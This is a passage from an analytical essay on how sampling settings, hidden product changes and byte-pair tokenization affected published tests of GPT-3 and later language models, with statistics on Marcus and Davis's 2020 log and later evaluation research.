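Marcus and Davis gave only overall totals, in which successes and failures were nearly equal. Grouping their marks by sampling setting gives two quite different results.

| Settings | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | 82 | 48 (59%) | 29 (35%) | 5 (6%) |
| Summers-Stay's settings | 75 | 23 (31%) | 41 (55%) | 11 (15%) |

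Seven prompts ran only at temperature zero. The log's introduction gives the number as nine, but only seven lack a second run. The other 75 have one run at each setting, so the two settings can be compared story by story. In the next table, "no success" includes flawed continuations.

| | Success at Summers-Stay's settings | No success at Summers-Stay's settings |
|---|---|---|
| **Success at temperature zero** | 18 | 27 |
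| **No success at temperature zero** | 5 | 25 |

The two settings led to different verdicts on 32 of the 75 stories, and temperature zero did better on 27 of those. If neither setting had an advantage and the stories were independent, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{32}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{32} \approx 0.0001$$

This figure overstates the evidence because the stories weren't independent. For example, three of the 27 are versions of the story about a contaminated drink. But the stories would have to overlap a lot for chance to explain a split of 27 to 5.

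One of the clearest examples is a story in which Anna has studied for a physics test for days, while Lucy has only glanced over the textbook the night before. The prompt ends with "Not surprisingly, therefore," and GPT-3 has to finish the sentence. At temperature zero, Lucy did worse than Anna. At Summers-Stay's settings, Lucy did fine and Anna did poorly. Marcus and Davis then found a typo in the prompt and had both runs repeated. Lucy again did worse at temperature zero and got a good grade at Summers-Stay's settings. GPT-3's most probable text was sensible, but the wrong ending can't have been very rare if it turned up in both random runs.

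In two runs on each of 75 stories, GPT-3 succeeded at least once on 50 (67%) and both times on only 18 (24%). A defender of GPT-3 who chose the better run for each story could have published 50 successes, and a critic who chose the worse run could have published 57 failures.

### Other explanations for the gap

Summers-Stay ran each prompt only once at his own settings, which make GPT-3's output random. If GPT-3 would have continued a story well half the time, the log's mark for that story was equally likely to be a pass or a fail. The 31% is a reasonable estimate of how often GPT-3 succeeded on these stories at these settings, but the mark for any single story is weak evidence. If GPT-3 had a 31% chance of success on a story, it would fail a single run 69% of the time and five runs in a row 16% of the time.

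The marking also favoured temperature zero. GPT-3 tended to repeat itself at that setting, and Marcus and Davis decided not to count repetition as a mistake. At the random settings, it tended to add a new and often silly sentence, which they did count. In their comments on six of the 27 stories that succeeded only at temperature zero, they accepted the beginning of the other run and objected to what came next. In one of these stories, somebody has put a sack of potatoes on top of the flour. GPT-3 correctly wrote that you need to move the potatoes, but then added that someone had stolen the butter.

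Marking both habits the other way gives an estimate of how much this matters. If those six runs count as successes, and the four temperature-zero successes that repeated a whole sentence count as failures, the gap is smaller but still large, with temperature zero doing better on 19 stories and Summers-Stay's settings on seven.

The way Marcus and Davis chose the stories may also have widened the gap. They had dropped every story that AI Dungeon continued sensibly. The game had therefore already failed once on each remaining story with random sampling, which might make those stories harder at Summers-Stay's settings than at temperature zero.

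Even if the whole gap is real, temperature may not be its only cause, because the second run changed three settings at once. The frequency penalty may also have hurt the results, since a sensible ending to a story about flour often has to repeat the word "flour". Summers-Stay would have had to change one setting at a time and run each story repeatedly to separate the effects.

### The settings missing from the article

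*GPT-3, Bloviator* gives no sampling settings for its six failures. Comparing their wording with the log shows that five came from runs at temperature zero. The other, the lemonade stirred with a cigarette, came from a run with Summers-Stay's settings.

| Printed failure | Setting of the printed run | Mark for the other run |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice | Temperature zero | Failure |
| Table and doorway | Temperature zero | Success |
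| Bathing suit | Temperature zero | Failure |
| Dry cleaner's | Temperature zero | No other run |
| Jack's top | Temperature zero | Failure |
| Lemonade and cigarette | Summers-Stay's | Success |

Readers couldn't tell from the article that GPT-3 had also continued two of the six prompts sensibly, with the wording unchanged. Marcus and Davis weren't hiding anything, since the article linked to the log, which gives the settings for every run. But the article would have been more convincing if they had replaced those two prompts, the table and the cigarette, with two of the 25 stories in the log that succeeded at neither setting.

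The two stories count against inferring from these two answers that GPT-3 has "only the dimmest sense" of what words mean, as the article put it. But no single choice of settings would have fixed both, since the table story failed at temperature zero and the lemonade story succeeded there. Marcus and Davis had complained that users can't know in advance which wording will work, and users couldn't know which settings would work either.

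### How temperature zero can miss the likeliest answer

It might seem that a tester who wants GPT-3's best answer should always use temperature zero. The log mostly supports this, but the setting picks the most probable next token, which is not the same as the most probable answer. Suppose an answer has two steps and GPT-3 gives these probabilities:

| First token | Probability | Probability of its best continuation | Probability of the whole answer |
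|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |

In this example, token A has a probability of 0.40 and token B has 0.35. A could be a word like "The", which can begin many different answers, while B begins practically only one, the right one. At temperature zero, the decoder picks A because it is the more likely token, then completes an answer with a probability of only 0.12. The answer beginning with B is more than twice as likely, but temperature zero never produces it. Getting the same wrong answer every time would look like proof that the model doesn't know the right one.

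Sampling at temperature 1 would produce the B answer in about one run out of three. The chance that it appears at least once among 20 samples is

$$1 - (1 - 0.315)^{20} \approx 0.9995$$

Best-of ranking would then select it, since no other complete answer in this example is as probable.

In the comments on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, Gwern Branwen warned that if GPT-3 fails a prompt at temperature zero, it will fail every time, even if sampling at temperature 1 and ranking the results would give the right answer nearly 100% of the time. Branwen added that this had happened with some of the failures people were sharing, but didn't say which.

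Ranking samples by probability might have fixed five stories in Marcus and Davis's log, which failed or were flawed at temperature zero but succeeded at Summers-Stay's settings. In one, you have a large hole in your jeans on Valentine's Day. At temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote that you decide to wear a skirt that you don't own. At Summers-Stay's settings, it wrote that you consider your suit pants, which would be uncomfortable. But ranking would have chosen the good ending only if it was more probable than the bad ones, and the log doesn't record probabilities.

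Branwen thought ranking helped much less with creative writing than with tricky questions, where it was most useful and often seemed to find the right answer when ordinary sampling had failed. Its success on questions makes sense if the wrong answers are scattered. When GPT-3 gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and ten different wrong answers 0.07 each, a single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but ranking many samples will almost always return the right answer.

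The same method lowers the success rate when one particular mistake is more probable than the right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a popular misconception has 0.5, a single sample is right a fifth of the time. With 20 samples, the misconception is almost certain to appear, and ranking will place it above the right answer, so the success rate drops to practically zero.

Branwen pointed out that best-of ranking over $n$ completions costs $n$ times as much as generating one. In the example with A and B, eight samples are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the better answer, and going from eight to 20 adds less than five percentage points.

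Another commenter in the same discussion objected that using best-of ranking means testing a different algorithm, so different results shouldn't be surprising. That is true, but it also applies to temperature zero, because GPT-3 itself only produces probabilities and every published answer also depends on some rule for turning them into text. To say what GPT-3 "believes", a critic has to explain why temperature zero is the right rule. A defender who uses ranking has to admit that most users in 2020 saw one unranked completion, and that AI Dungeon's players, as far as Branwen knew, couldn't use ranking at all.

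### What AI Dungeon changed out of sight

People who used OpenAI's interface could at least see their settings. AI Dungeon's players couldn't, and many of them published their games as tests of GPT-3. Besides the first reply from GPT-2 and the extra training on text adventures, Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00, mentioned three other changes that a player had no way to detect:

- The model received only about the last 1,000 tokens of the game, less than half of what GPT-3 could take in.
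- Walton's company disabled certain tokens, to improve the output or make it safer.
- The software cut off the output at certain points, such as unfinished sentences.

Each of the five changes could produce a failure that had nothing to do with GPT-3's abilities. With a window of 1,000 tokens, a careful introduction like Cammarata's could drop out of the prompt during a long session without the player noticing. Disabling a token sets its probability to zero and raises the probabilities of the others, so an answer that needs the token can't appear at any temperature. The extra training was a larger change because it altered the model's parameters. Players who wanted to test whether GPT-3 understood everyday life were using a version that the developer had trained to write adventures.

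One player noticed the effects of the switch to GPT-2 before Walton had explained it. The player built up a conversation about an ethical dilemma one line at a time and then asked which of two buttons to press. Seven out of ten replies chose the button that would save people. When the player pasted in the same conversation as a single prompt, only five out of ten replies made sense, and only one chose that button. This was puzzling, because a language model's replies shouldn't depend on how the text in its prompt was entered. Walton's post made the cause clear, since the pasted conversation counted as a custom prompt and GPT-2 had therefore written the replies to it.

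Walton insisted that GPT-2 handled only a very small share of requests and that almost the whole game ran on GPT-3. But testers were much more likely than ordinary players to write a custom prompt and judge the first output. One person complained to him that they had bought the premium version specifically to get GPT-3. When someone suggested adding a notice, Walton agreed.

Companies still sometimes serve a different model from the one users think they are testing. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count identical items in a list, and recorded the list length at which each model lost count and the wrong answers it gave. This pattern was distinctive enough to identify a model. They then tested models sold by a reseller, including eight of the ten listed as Claude, three of the four listed as GPT and both listed as Grok. Those listed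 as Claude all behaved like one model, and those listed as GPT or Grok all behaved like one small OpenAI model. The reseller's operator later confirmed both substitutions.

### How much settings move scores today

Researchers have since measured the effects of settings much more systematically than anyone did in 2020. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models trained to work through math problems in writing before answering. They used three sets of problems, including 30 from a 2024 American competition, and changed one factor at a time.

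| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15% |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8% |
| Hardware, on the 30 competition problems | Up to 8% |
| Only the random seed, over 20 runs | A standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points |

The seed is the number that starts the random choices, so the last row shows how much the score varies by chance alone. With 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. If the standard deviation is ten points, averaging ten runs reduces the typical sampling error to about three points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

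Several research groups had reported that reinforcement learning (further training that rewards correct answers) improved a small DeepSeek model's performance on the 30 competition problems. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the improved models under the same conditions, none of the gains exceeded the variation between repeated runs of the original model. The five-point difference in Marcus and Davis's comparison between 2020 and 2022 was also too small to distinguish from chance.

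Higher temperatures generally gave these models better, though more variable, scores, which is the opposite of what happened in the 2020 log. Looping may be one reason. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex math and reasoning. GPT-3 also repeated itself at temperature zero, but this did little harm in a story that needed only one good sentence. A model that has to write several pages of reasoning before its answer may never reach it if it starts to loop.

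Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest testing each model at the temperature that suits it best. People who blamed GPT-3's failures on bad settings would have welcomed this, and it is fairer than forcing one temperature on every model. But if someone tries 11 temperatures on 30 problems and reports the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck. Choosing the temperature on one set of problems and reporting the score on another would be safer.

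A newer setting controls how much a model reasons in writing before it answers, and its effect depends heavily on the task. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the typical model used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. On a different task, tracking objects as they are swapped, reasoning improved the results severalfold.

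### Temperature settings that no longer work

Rerunning the 2020 comparison on current models would be difficult because some no longer let users choose a temperature. Dai and Fan requested temperature zero from all 205 models in their study, and 33 offered no control over it: 27 OpenAI models, five recent Anthropic models and one from Google. Some returned an error, but others accepted the setting and ignored it, so a tester could publish a temperature that was never in effect. Google has also told developers that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore both temperature and top-p.

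Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Dai and Fan repeated part of their counting test five times on ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent model in the study that accepted temperature zero, ran at that setting, while the other nine sampled at random. Sonnet lost count at 370 items in three of the repeats, at 407 in another and at 424 in the last. This was the widest spread of the ten, and its individual replies agreed with each other no more often than the other models' did. One possible cause is that tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can decide a near tie between two tokens, which changes the text that follows.

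Marcus and Davis's log describes GPT-3 as deterministic at temperature zero, but it contains no repeated runs of an identical prompt at that setting that would test this. Some of the 48 successes and 29 failures at temperature zero may therefore also have involved luck.

### What evaluators disclose

Researchers now report the temperature fairly often. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected the settings behind the published scores of 21 reasoning models and found a temperature for 20. But the temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and the number of runs from one to 64, so the scores still weren't comparable.

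Error bars are rarer. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software tool for calculating them, argues that researchers have largely treated scores as exact measurements. It notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. It also cites a finding that the usual error bars can be less than a third of the right size when a test samples the same question repeatedly. If a model always gets the same 15 of 30 problems right, running it 64 times produces 1,920 answers but no new information about how it would do on other problems. A formula that treats all 1,920 as independent makes the error bar eight times too small. The eight failures that Marcus and Davis recorded for a single example, about an astronaut and eclipses, are a milder case of the same problem.

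The most careful recent papers also report what the researchers couldn't control. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist with entries for temperature, seed and number of runs. The researchers requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but two OpenAI models accepted only 1.0. The developer of a third model, Kimi K2.5, lists its temperature as fixed, and the service that provided access doesn't report the value it used. According to the checklist, the researchers didn't set a sampling seed, and the numerical precision at which the models ran may have varied.

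Other proposals cover more than sampling settings. *EvalCards* (2025) describes a standard summary of the conditions needed to repeat an evaluation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends reporting how much scores vary with prompt wording and keeping the full text of every answer so that others can rescore it under different rules.

Marcus and Davis's 2020 log was better documented than most GPT-3 tests from around that time. They listed the settings and printed every continuation in full, including the ones that weakened their case. Lacker didn't report a temperature, and neither did Hofstadter two years later. The log's main gap was the lack of repeated runs. A few more runs of each story at Summers-Stay's settings would have shown which failures were typical and which were due to chance.

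## Tokenization and the failures at rhyme, spelling and arithmetic

Some of GPT-3's mistakes seemed to persist whatever the temperature setting or the wording of the prompt. GPT-3 could explain what a rhyme is and then write a poem that didn't rhyme, or write working code but get a five-digit sum wrong. Gwern Branwen blamed most published failures on bad prompts and settings, but thought byte-pair encoding caused these. The encoding combines characters into tokens before the model processes the text, so in Branwen's view GPT-3 never received the individual letters and digits it needed.

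### How byte-pair encoding hides letters

Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, joins them into a new piece, and repeats this until the list of pieces is long enough. Here are three merges on the text "cat cat cat hat hat rat", leaving the spaces aside:

| Merge | Times the pair occurs | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
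| a + t | 6 | c-at c-at c-at h-at h-at r-at |
| c + at | 3 | cat cat cat h-at h-at r-at |
| h + at | 2 | cat cat cat hat hat r-at |

The list now has eight pieces: the letters a, c, h, r and t, and the new pieces "at", "cat" and "hat". If they are numbered 1 to 8 in that order, the model receives 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 4, 6 in place of 18 letters. The method is meant to shorten the text, and Branwen estimated that it let GPT-3 fit up to three times as much into its window.

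All three words rhyme, but the numbers 7 and 8 don't show that "cat" and "hat" end in the same sound, or that both contain piece 6. The software splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them, so "chat" becomes "c" and "hat", which splits the single sound "ch".

GPT-3 used the token list that OpenAI had made this way for GPT-2. Most words on the list include the preceding space, so a word has one token after a space and a different one at the start of a line. Capitalization also changes how a word is tokenized. In *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist compared "hello", "Hello" and "HELLO" to words in three different languages. A model that has learned that "hello" and "Hello" are the same word still has to learn separately that "great" and "Great" are the same word.

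Numbers split even less predictably. Nostalgebraist went through all the numbers from 0 to 9999, each with a space in front.

| Digits in the number | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Four | 2.0% | 95.7% | 2.4% |

The splits also fall in different places. The number 2500 is a single token, 3500 is "35" and "00", and 4500 is "4" and "500". If a number consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and token $t_k$ has $\ell_k$ digits, its value is

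$$N = \sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k \cdot 10^{\,\ell_{k+1} + \dots + \ell_n}$$

The tokenizer splits 3500 into "35" and "00" but 4500 into "4" and "500", so the first token counts hundreds in one number and thousands in the other. To add the numbers correctly, a model has to account for how many digits each token contains, which the token's ID doesn't indicate. If the user types 3,500 and 4,500, both numbers split at the comma, and the thousands line up. Some irregularity remains, because a group of three digits can still be one token or two.

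A model can learn how tokens are spelled, but only from indirect evidence. *The “spelling miracle”*, a post about GPT-3's spelling, describes how researchers trained a small network to decide whether a token contained a given letter. The network used only the token's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it, and was right about 94% of the time. The researchers suggested two ways a model could learn this. Some letters are common in certain parts of speech, so a token that behaves like an English adverb probably contains an "l" and a "y". The tokenizer also splits related strings differently, which sometimes exposes a part of a word that is usually hidden.

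The 94% figure covers only whether a letter is present, not how often or where it occurs, and a model needs both for an anagram. Rhyme also depends on how words sound, and even a reader who sees every letter can't tell from the spelling alone that "cough" and "though" don't rhyme.

### Spaces between the letters

Branwen's hypothesis started from GPT-3's uneven improvement over GPT-2. GPT-3 was far better at satire and parody, but it had improved less than Branwen expected at rhymes, puns, alliteration, anagrams and arithmetic, which all depend on the sounds, letters or digits that make up a word or number. GPT-3 seemed to have learned what a pun was and attempted one in the right place, but it used words that didn't sound alike.

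If GPT-3 failed because tokenization hid the letters within words, exposing those letters should help. Branwen typed anagrams with a space between the letters, so that each letter was the same token in the scrambled and unscrambled versions, and GPT-3 seemed to improve considerably. GPT-3 also failed to write acrostics, poems in which the first letters of the lines spell a word, in ordinary text, but succeeded when the prompt showed the relevant letters separately. Branwen gave no success rates for either task, so these reports are evidence that exposing letters helps, but they don't show how much.

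OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reports results from two word puzzles that fit the tokenization explanation. In one, GPT-3 had to restore a word whose letters were separated by random spaces or punctuation marks, and in the other, a word spelled backwards. With solved examples in the prompt, it got 67.2% of the separated words right and 0.4% of the backward ones. The separators forced the tokenizer to split a word into single letters, while a backward word was split into a few odd fragments. But the separated letters were also in the right order already, which makes that puzzle easier for anyone. Asking GPT-3 to reverse words with spaced letters would have shown how much the spacing contributed.

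In the best-known case, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell got access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and tested it on letter puzzles invented by Douglas Hofstadter, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqr change to?" She had written a program to solve these puzzles in the 1980s. GPT-3 performed "abysmally", and she posted the results on Twitter. Several people told her to put spaces between the letters. When she did, GPT-3 began to give the right answers, and she joked that her old program was "toast".

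Some readers took the joke as a finding, so Mitchell ran a more careful test in *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* She kept the spaces, used the default temperature of 0.7, and gave GPT-3 each prompt five times.

| Puzzle, with spaced letters | Solved examples in the prompt | Right answers out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Advance the last letter of a short sequence | 1 | 5 |
| The same with a longer sequence | 2 | 0 |
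| The same with a longer sequence | 3 | 5 |
| Advance the last pair in a sequence of doubled letters | 1 | 5 |
| The same with a longer sequence | 1 | 2 |
| The same with a longer sequence | 2 | 1 |
| The same with each letter repeated four times | 3 | 0 |

GPT-3 had access to every letter in this test and still failed many of the puzzles, so tokenization can't explain everything that went wrong. On puzzles with single letters, adding a third example to the prompt raised its correct answers from zero to five. On puzzles with repeated letters, more examples did not improve its results, although the last puzzle was also harder.

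Mitchell also didn't repeat the unspaced prompts five times each, a comparison that would have helped Branwen's case. The only evidence that spacing helped is therefore her first informal attempt. It is still fairly convincing, because GPT-3 solved several puzzles it had failed as soon as she added spaces.

The argument over these puzzles continued for years. A later paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy without examples. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) replied with their own letter puzzles and found that GPT-3 failed even the easiest variants.

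### Sums with and without commas

OpenAI's paper also provides a baseline for arithmetic. The researchers gave GPT-3 random sums written without commas, with either no solved examples or 50.

| Digits, at most | Addition, no examples | Addition, 50 examples | Subtraction, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9.3% | 9.9% |

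GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which the researchers took as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

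Accuracy fell most steeply between three and four digits, as Branwen's hypothesis would predict, since four-digit numbers almost never fit into one token. But longer sums also require more carrying, so the table can't separate the two causes.

Matt Brockman, another early user, tested how commas affected GPT-3's accuracy on thousands of sums of different sizes. According to Branwen, accuracy rose several-fold with commas and further with dollar signs. Elsewhere Branwen put the gain at about threefold. But tripling the score OpenAI reported on five-digit additions would still leave more than 70% of the answers wrong.

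Branwen also reran a failure that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti had published as an example of GPT-3's limits. They had asked it to solve $x + 40000 = 100000$, and it answered 50000. With commas in the numbers, a low temperature and best-of ranking over 20 completions, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, 60,000. Branwen reported that GPT-3 still answered incorrectly without commas, which suggests that the ranking alone did not produce the correct answer.

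The tokenization hypothesis doesn't easily explain why dollar signs helped, because a dollar sign doesn't show which digits are hundreds and which are thousands. Branwen suggested that GPT-3 may have learned arithmetic mostly from financial writing, where many of the numbers are sums of other numbers on the page. Such writing usually has commas too, so commas could have helped by making the prompt look like an account book, just as the line "award-winning short story" led GPT-3 to write better prose.

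Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) found a way around this problem by training T5, a language model from Google, to add numbers written in several formats. The model failed to learn five-digit addition with ordinary tokens, but it learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits when each digit had a marker for its place value, so that 32 became "3 10e1 2". No account book contains numbers in that format, so the format's advantage can't come from resembling a particular kind of document. But Nogueira and colleagues changed the model's parameters by training it on each format, which GPT-3's users couldn't do. Their models also never learned, in any format, a rule that worked for numbers longer than the ones in training.

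Singh and Strouse (2024) tested how changing only the prompt affected arithmetic in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tokenizer for these models splits a number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1234567 becomes "123", "456" and "7". Adding commas makes the groups start from the right, giving "1", "234" and "567", which lines up the place values of the numbers being added. On sums of seven to nine digits, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Other separators in the same places also helped, so familiarity with commas wasn't the main reason.

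Many of the errors without commas came in sums whose answer was a digit longer than the numbers being added, so the digit groups in the answer no longer matched those in the numbers. This is strong evidence that uneven splitting causes mistakes. However, the difference in accuracy with and without commas was smaller in larger models, and a model could remove much of it by first rewriting the numbers with commas.

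GPT-3 may also have had too little computation for each token. It does a fixed amount of computation before producing each token, and it writes sums from left to right. But the first digit can depend on the last. For example, $4998 + 5001$ is 9999, while $4999 + 5001$ is 10000. GPT-3 would therefore have to work out every carry before writing anything. Researchers found that small models trained from scratch learned addition from far fewer examples when the answers were written backwards, starting with the units. Those models received each digit separately, so the order of writing causes difficulty even when numbers aren't split into uneven tokens.

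Extra commas or spaces also give a model more tokens, and therefore more computation, which could explain some of the 2020 improvements. Singh and Strouse checked for this by adding separators to numbers while still grouping the digits from the left. The extra tokens alone didn't produce the same gain.

Prompting a model to write out its steps is another way to give it more computation, but this didn't always work on GPT-3. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describes a test with three solved examples and 100 pairs of numbers for each length. The first version of the written steps did not seem to help GPT-3. The steps required it to handle individual digits, which its tokenizer didn't separate. Another prompt, in *1+1=3. Wait, no, 1+1=2*, improved accuracy by having the model check and correct a first answer.

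A shortage of examples explains less of the failure at arithmetic, because with OpenAI's 50 examples GPT-3's accuracy rose to 100% on two-digit addition but was still only 9.3% on five-digit addition. The uneven splitting of digits into tokens can't fully explain the errors on Kevin Lacker's counting questions, because GPT-3 wrote wrong answers such as "nine thousand and ninety-nine" in words.

### An invisible space in the jury question

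The log that Marcus and Davis published contains an accidental experiment on tokenization. Their prompt described a selection process that draws 60 potential jurors and releases 38, and it ended with the words "resulting in a jury of" followed by an extra space.

With the extra space, GPT-3 started a new line with "Page 133" and then wrote that the jury had twelve members. It then mentioned "the remaining forty-two" candidates, seven of whom were dismissed, leaving 35. Without the space, it wrote the correct answer, 22. Both runs used temperature zero, and the prompts looked identical. Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "ridiculously sensitive" to such spaces and blamed its tokenizer.

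They were probably right about the cause. When a prompt ends in "of", GPT-3 can continue with the token " 22", which includes the space. If the prompt already ends in a space, that token would add a second one, so GPT-3 has to use "22" without a space. A separate space token before a number was rare in its training data, because the tokenizer normally joins a space to whatever follows it. A space on its own is more common at the end of a line, for example in text copied from a scanned book, which would explain why GPT-3 continued with a page number.

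By contrast, restoring the missing word "juice" and correcting the typo in the story about Anna and Lucy changed none of the marks, although a human reader would notice either error long before a trailing space. With only one pair of runs for the space and two pairs for each typo, the comparison doesn't show how often a trailing space causes a failure. But the jury example is unusually clean, because removing the space gives GPT-3 no information about the answer, so the objection that a better prompt contains a hint doesn't apply.

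Correcting the space didn't fix GPT-3's other arithmetic errors. The model also got the question about 15 trophies wrong, and nobody reported a trailing space in that prompt. Marcus and Davis said this failure "takes the shine off" the success with the jury.

In 2020, Branwen noticed that a passage could consist of different tokens depending on whether the user typed it or GPT-3 generated it. The same mismatch can still occur in modern systems that convert a model's output to text and then back into tokens. The *‘LM tokenization’ directory*, a reading list on Branwen's website, includes a 2025 article on this "retokenization drift".

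### The prediction about rhyme

Branwen made a bolder claim about rhyme than about arithmetic. If tokenization had removed the sounds of words from the training data, there would be "no clever prompt programming trick which suddenly makes it fluently rhyme", and larger models would improve only slightly. This was surprising because Branwen had also argued that failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks an ability. But the claim about rhyme also rested on an account of what the model receives as input, which could turn out to be wrong.

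Branwen's claim that prompting could not make GPT-3 rhyme held up well for the 2020 model. Many users tried, some of them to prove the claim wrong, and Branwen reported that they all failed. Branwen also tried spacing out the letters and adding the International Phonetic Alphabet, which spells words by their sound, in several ways. GPT-3 knew the phonetic spelling of more English words than Branwen expected, but its poems didn't improve the way its anagrams and arithmetic had.

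A few rhymes were no evidence against the claim that GPT-3 could not rhyme, because it could have memorised common pairs. Branwen thought the inability became clear when a user asked for new rhymes or chose the words in advance. That is the right test, because without a fixed list of words it is too easy to dismiss every success as memorised. Nobody seems to have published the results of a large test of this kind.

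A shortage of examples is again an unlikely explanation. In 2021, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on more than 2,000 limericks, and it still failed to rhyme unless they used a rhyming dictionary to force rhymes. GPT-2 was a much weaker model, but 2,000 limericks are far more than anyone could fit into a GPT-3 prompt.

The claim about scale seemed right at first but later proved wrong. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was considerably better than GPT-3 overall but also couldn't write rhyming poetry. By 2023, models had almost the opposite problem. When a blogger asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude for a poem that does not rhyme, one reply was in couplets that rhymed "sky" with "sigh" and "face" with "embrace".

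Those are common rhymes, so they would not have impressed Branwen. Branwen later acknowledged that GPT-4 got many more puns, rhymes and spelling tasks right than GPT-3, though it still made mistakes that suggested it didn't fully understand them. The same was true of GPT-4's base model, so training to follow instructions can't be the only reason for the improvement. OpenAI had changed the training data and the tokenizer as well as the model's size, so it's unclear how much size contributed.

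In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it completed a rhyming couplet. They gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to that word but did not rhyme.

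The researchers also found internal activity that corresponded to the rhyming sound itself. This matters because Branwen had expected a model to need brute force, learning separately for every pair of words whether they rhyme. For 20,000 words, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 19{,}999}{2} \approx 200 \text{ million}$$

A model that learns the final sound of each word needs only 20,000 facts and can rhyme pairs it has never seen together. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do something closer to this. "Grab it" and "rabbit" rhyme across a word boundary, which their tokens don't directly show. So tokenization made rhyme hard to learn, but the training data still contained other evidence of how words sound, such as the poems themselves, phonetic spellings and misspellings.

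### Letters and digits in later models

Models improved more slowly at spelling than at rhyme. When Wired asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter, both failed. In 2024 users found that several leading assistants counted two r's in "strawberry". A model that receives the word as one or a few tokens has to recall its spelling, and knowing that a token contains an "r" isn't enough to count the r's.

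Writing out the letters first makes the question much easier because each letter then becomes a separate token. Models that reason in writing can do this without being told to. Counting itself is unlikely to be the main obstacle for current models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 could count hundreds of identical items in Dai and Fan's test.

A model can also learn to keep track of characters even though it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To start a new line in the right place, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers found that it adds up the lengths of the tokens and compares the total with the width of the earlier lines. It learned this from ordinary training text, which contains many documents with fixed line widths.

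The most direct test of Branwen's hypothesis is to train a model without tokens. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni et al., 2024) introduced a model that reads bytes, which for English text are single characters, and compared it with a token-based model trained on a similar amount of text. The byte-level model spelled almost every word correctly, while the token-based model spelled almost none. The byte-level model's average score on a set of letter and word tasks was also about twice as high. But it was hardly better at inserting or deleting a letter, so reading individual letters didn't automatically enable it to edit them.

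Branwen predicted in 2020 that developers would give up byte-pair encoding once longer inputs became practical. Most leading models still use tokens, as far as their developers have disclosed. Research on alternatives has continued, and a 2025 design called H-Net learns where to divide text during training.

Long sums remain difficult for models working without a calculator or code. Researchers who tested leading models from 2025 found that their accuracy at adding two whole numbers fell significantly as the numbers got longer. In most of the errors, the model either misaligned the digits or failed to carry correctly. These two mistakes explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. A model that receives digits in groups would be expected to misalign them. But a model can forget to carry even if it receives every digit separately,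 and OpenAI had already noticed this mistake in GPT-3.

### Limits of the model, the input format and the prompt

A practical way to tell whether the model or the prompt caused a failure is to see what change fixes it. GPT-3 correctly subtracted 38 from 60 once somebody deleted a space, so the prompt caused the wrong answer. The comma results are similar, but commas only made right answers more frequent. In both cases GPT-3 could do more than the original test had shown.

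The tokenizer was still part of what OpenAI offered, and customers couldn't replace it. A user who didn't know about tokens had no reason to suspect that a space at the end of a line might affect the answer. Marcus and Davis could therefore fairly count the jury answer against GPT-3's reliability, even though it was poor evidence about the model's arithmetic.

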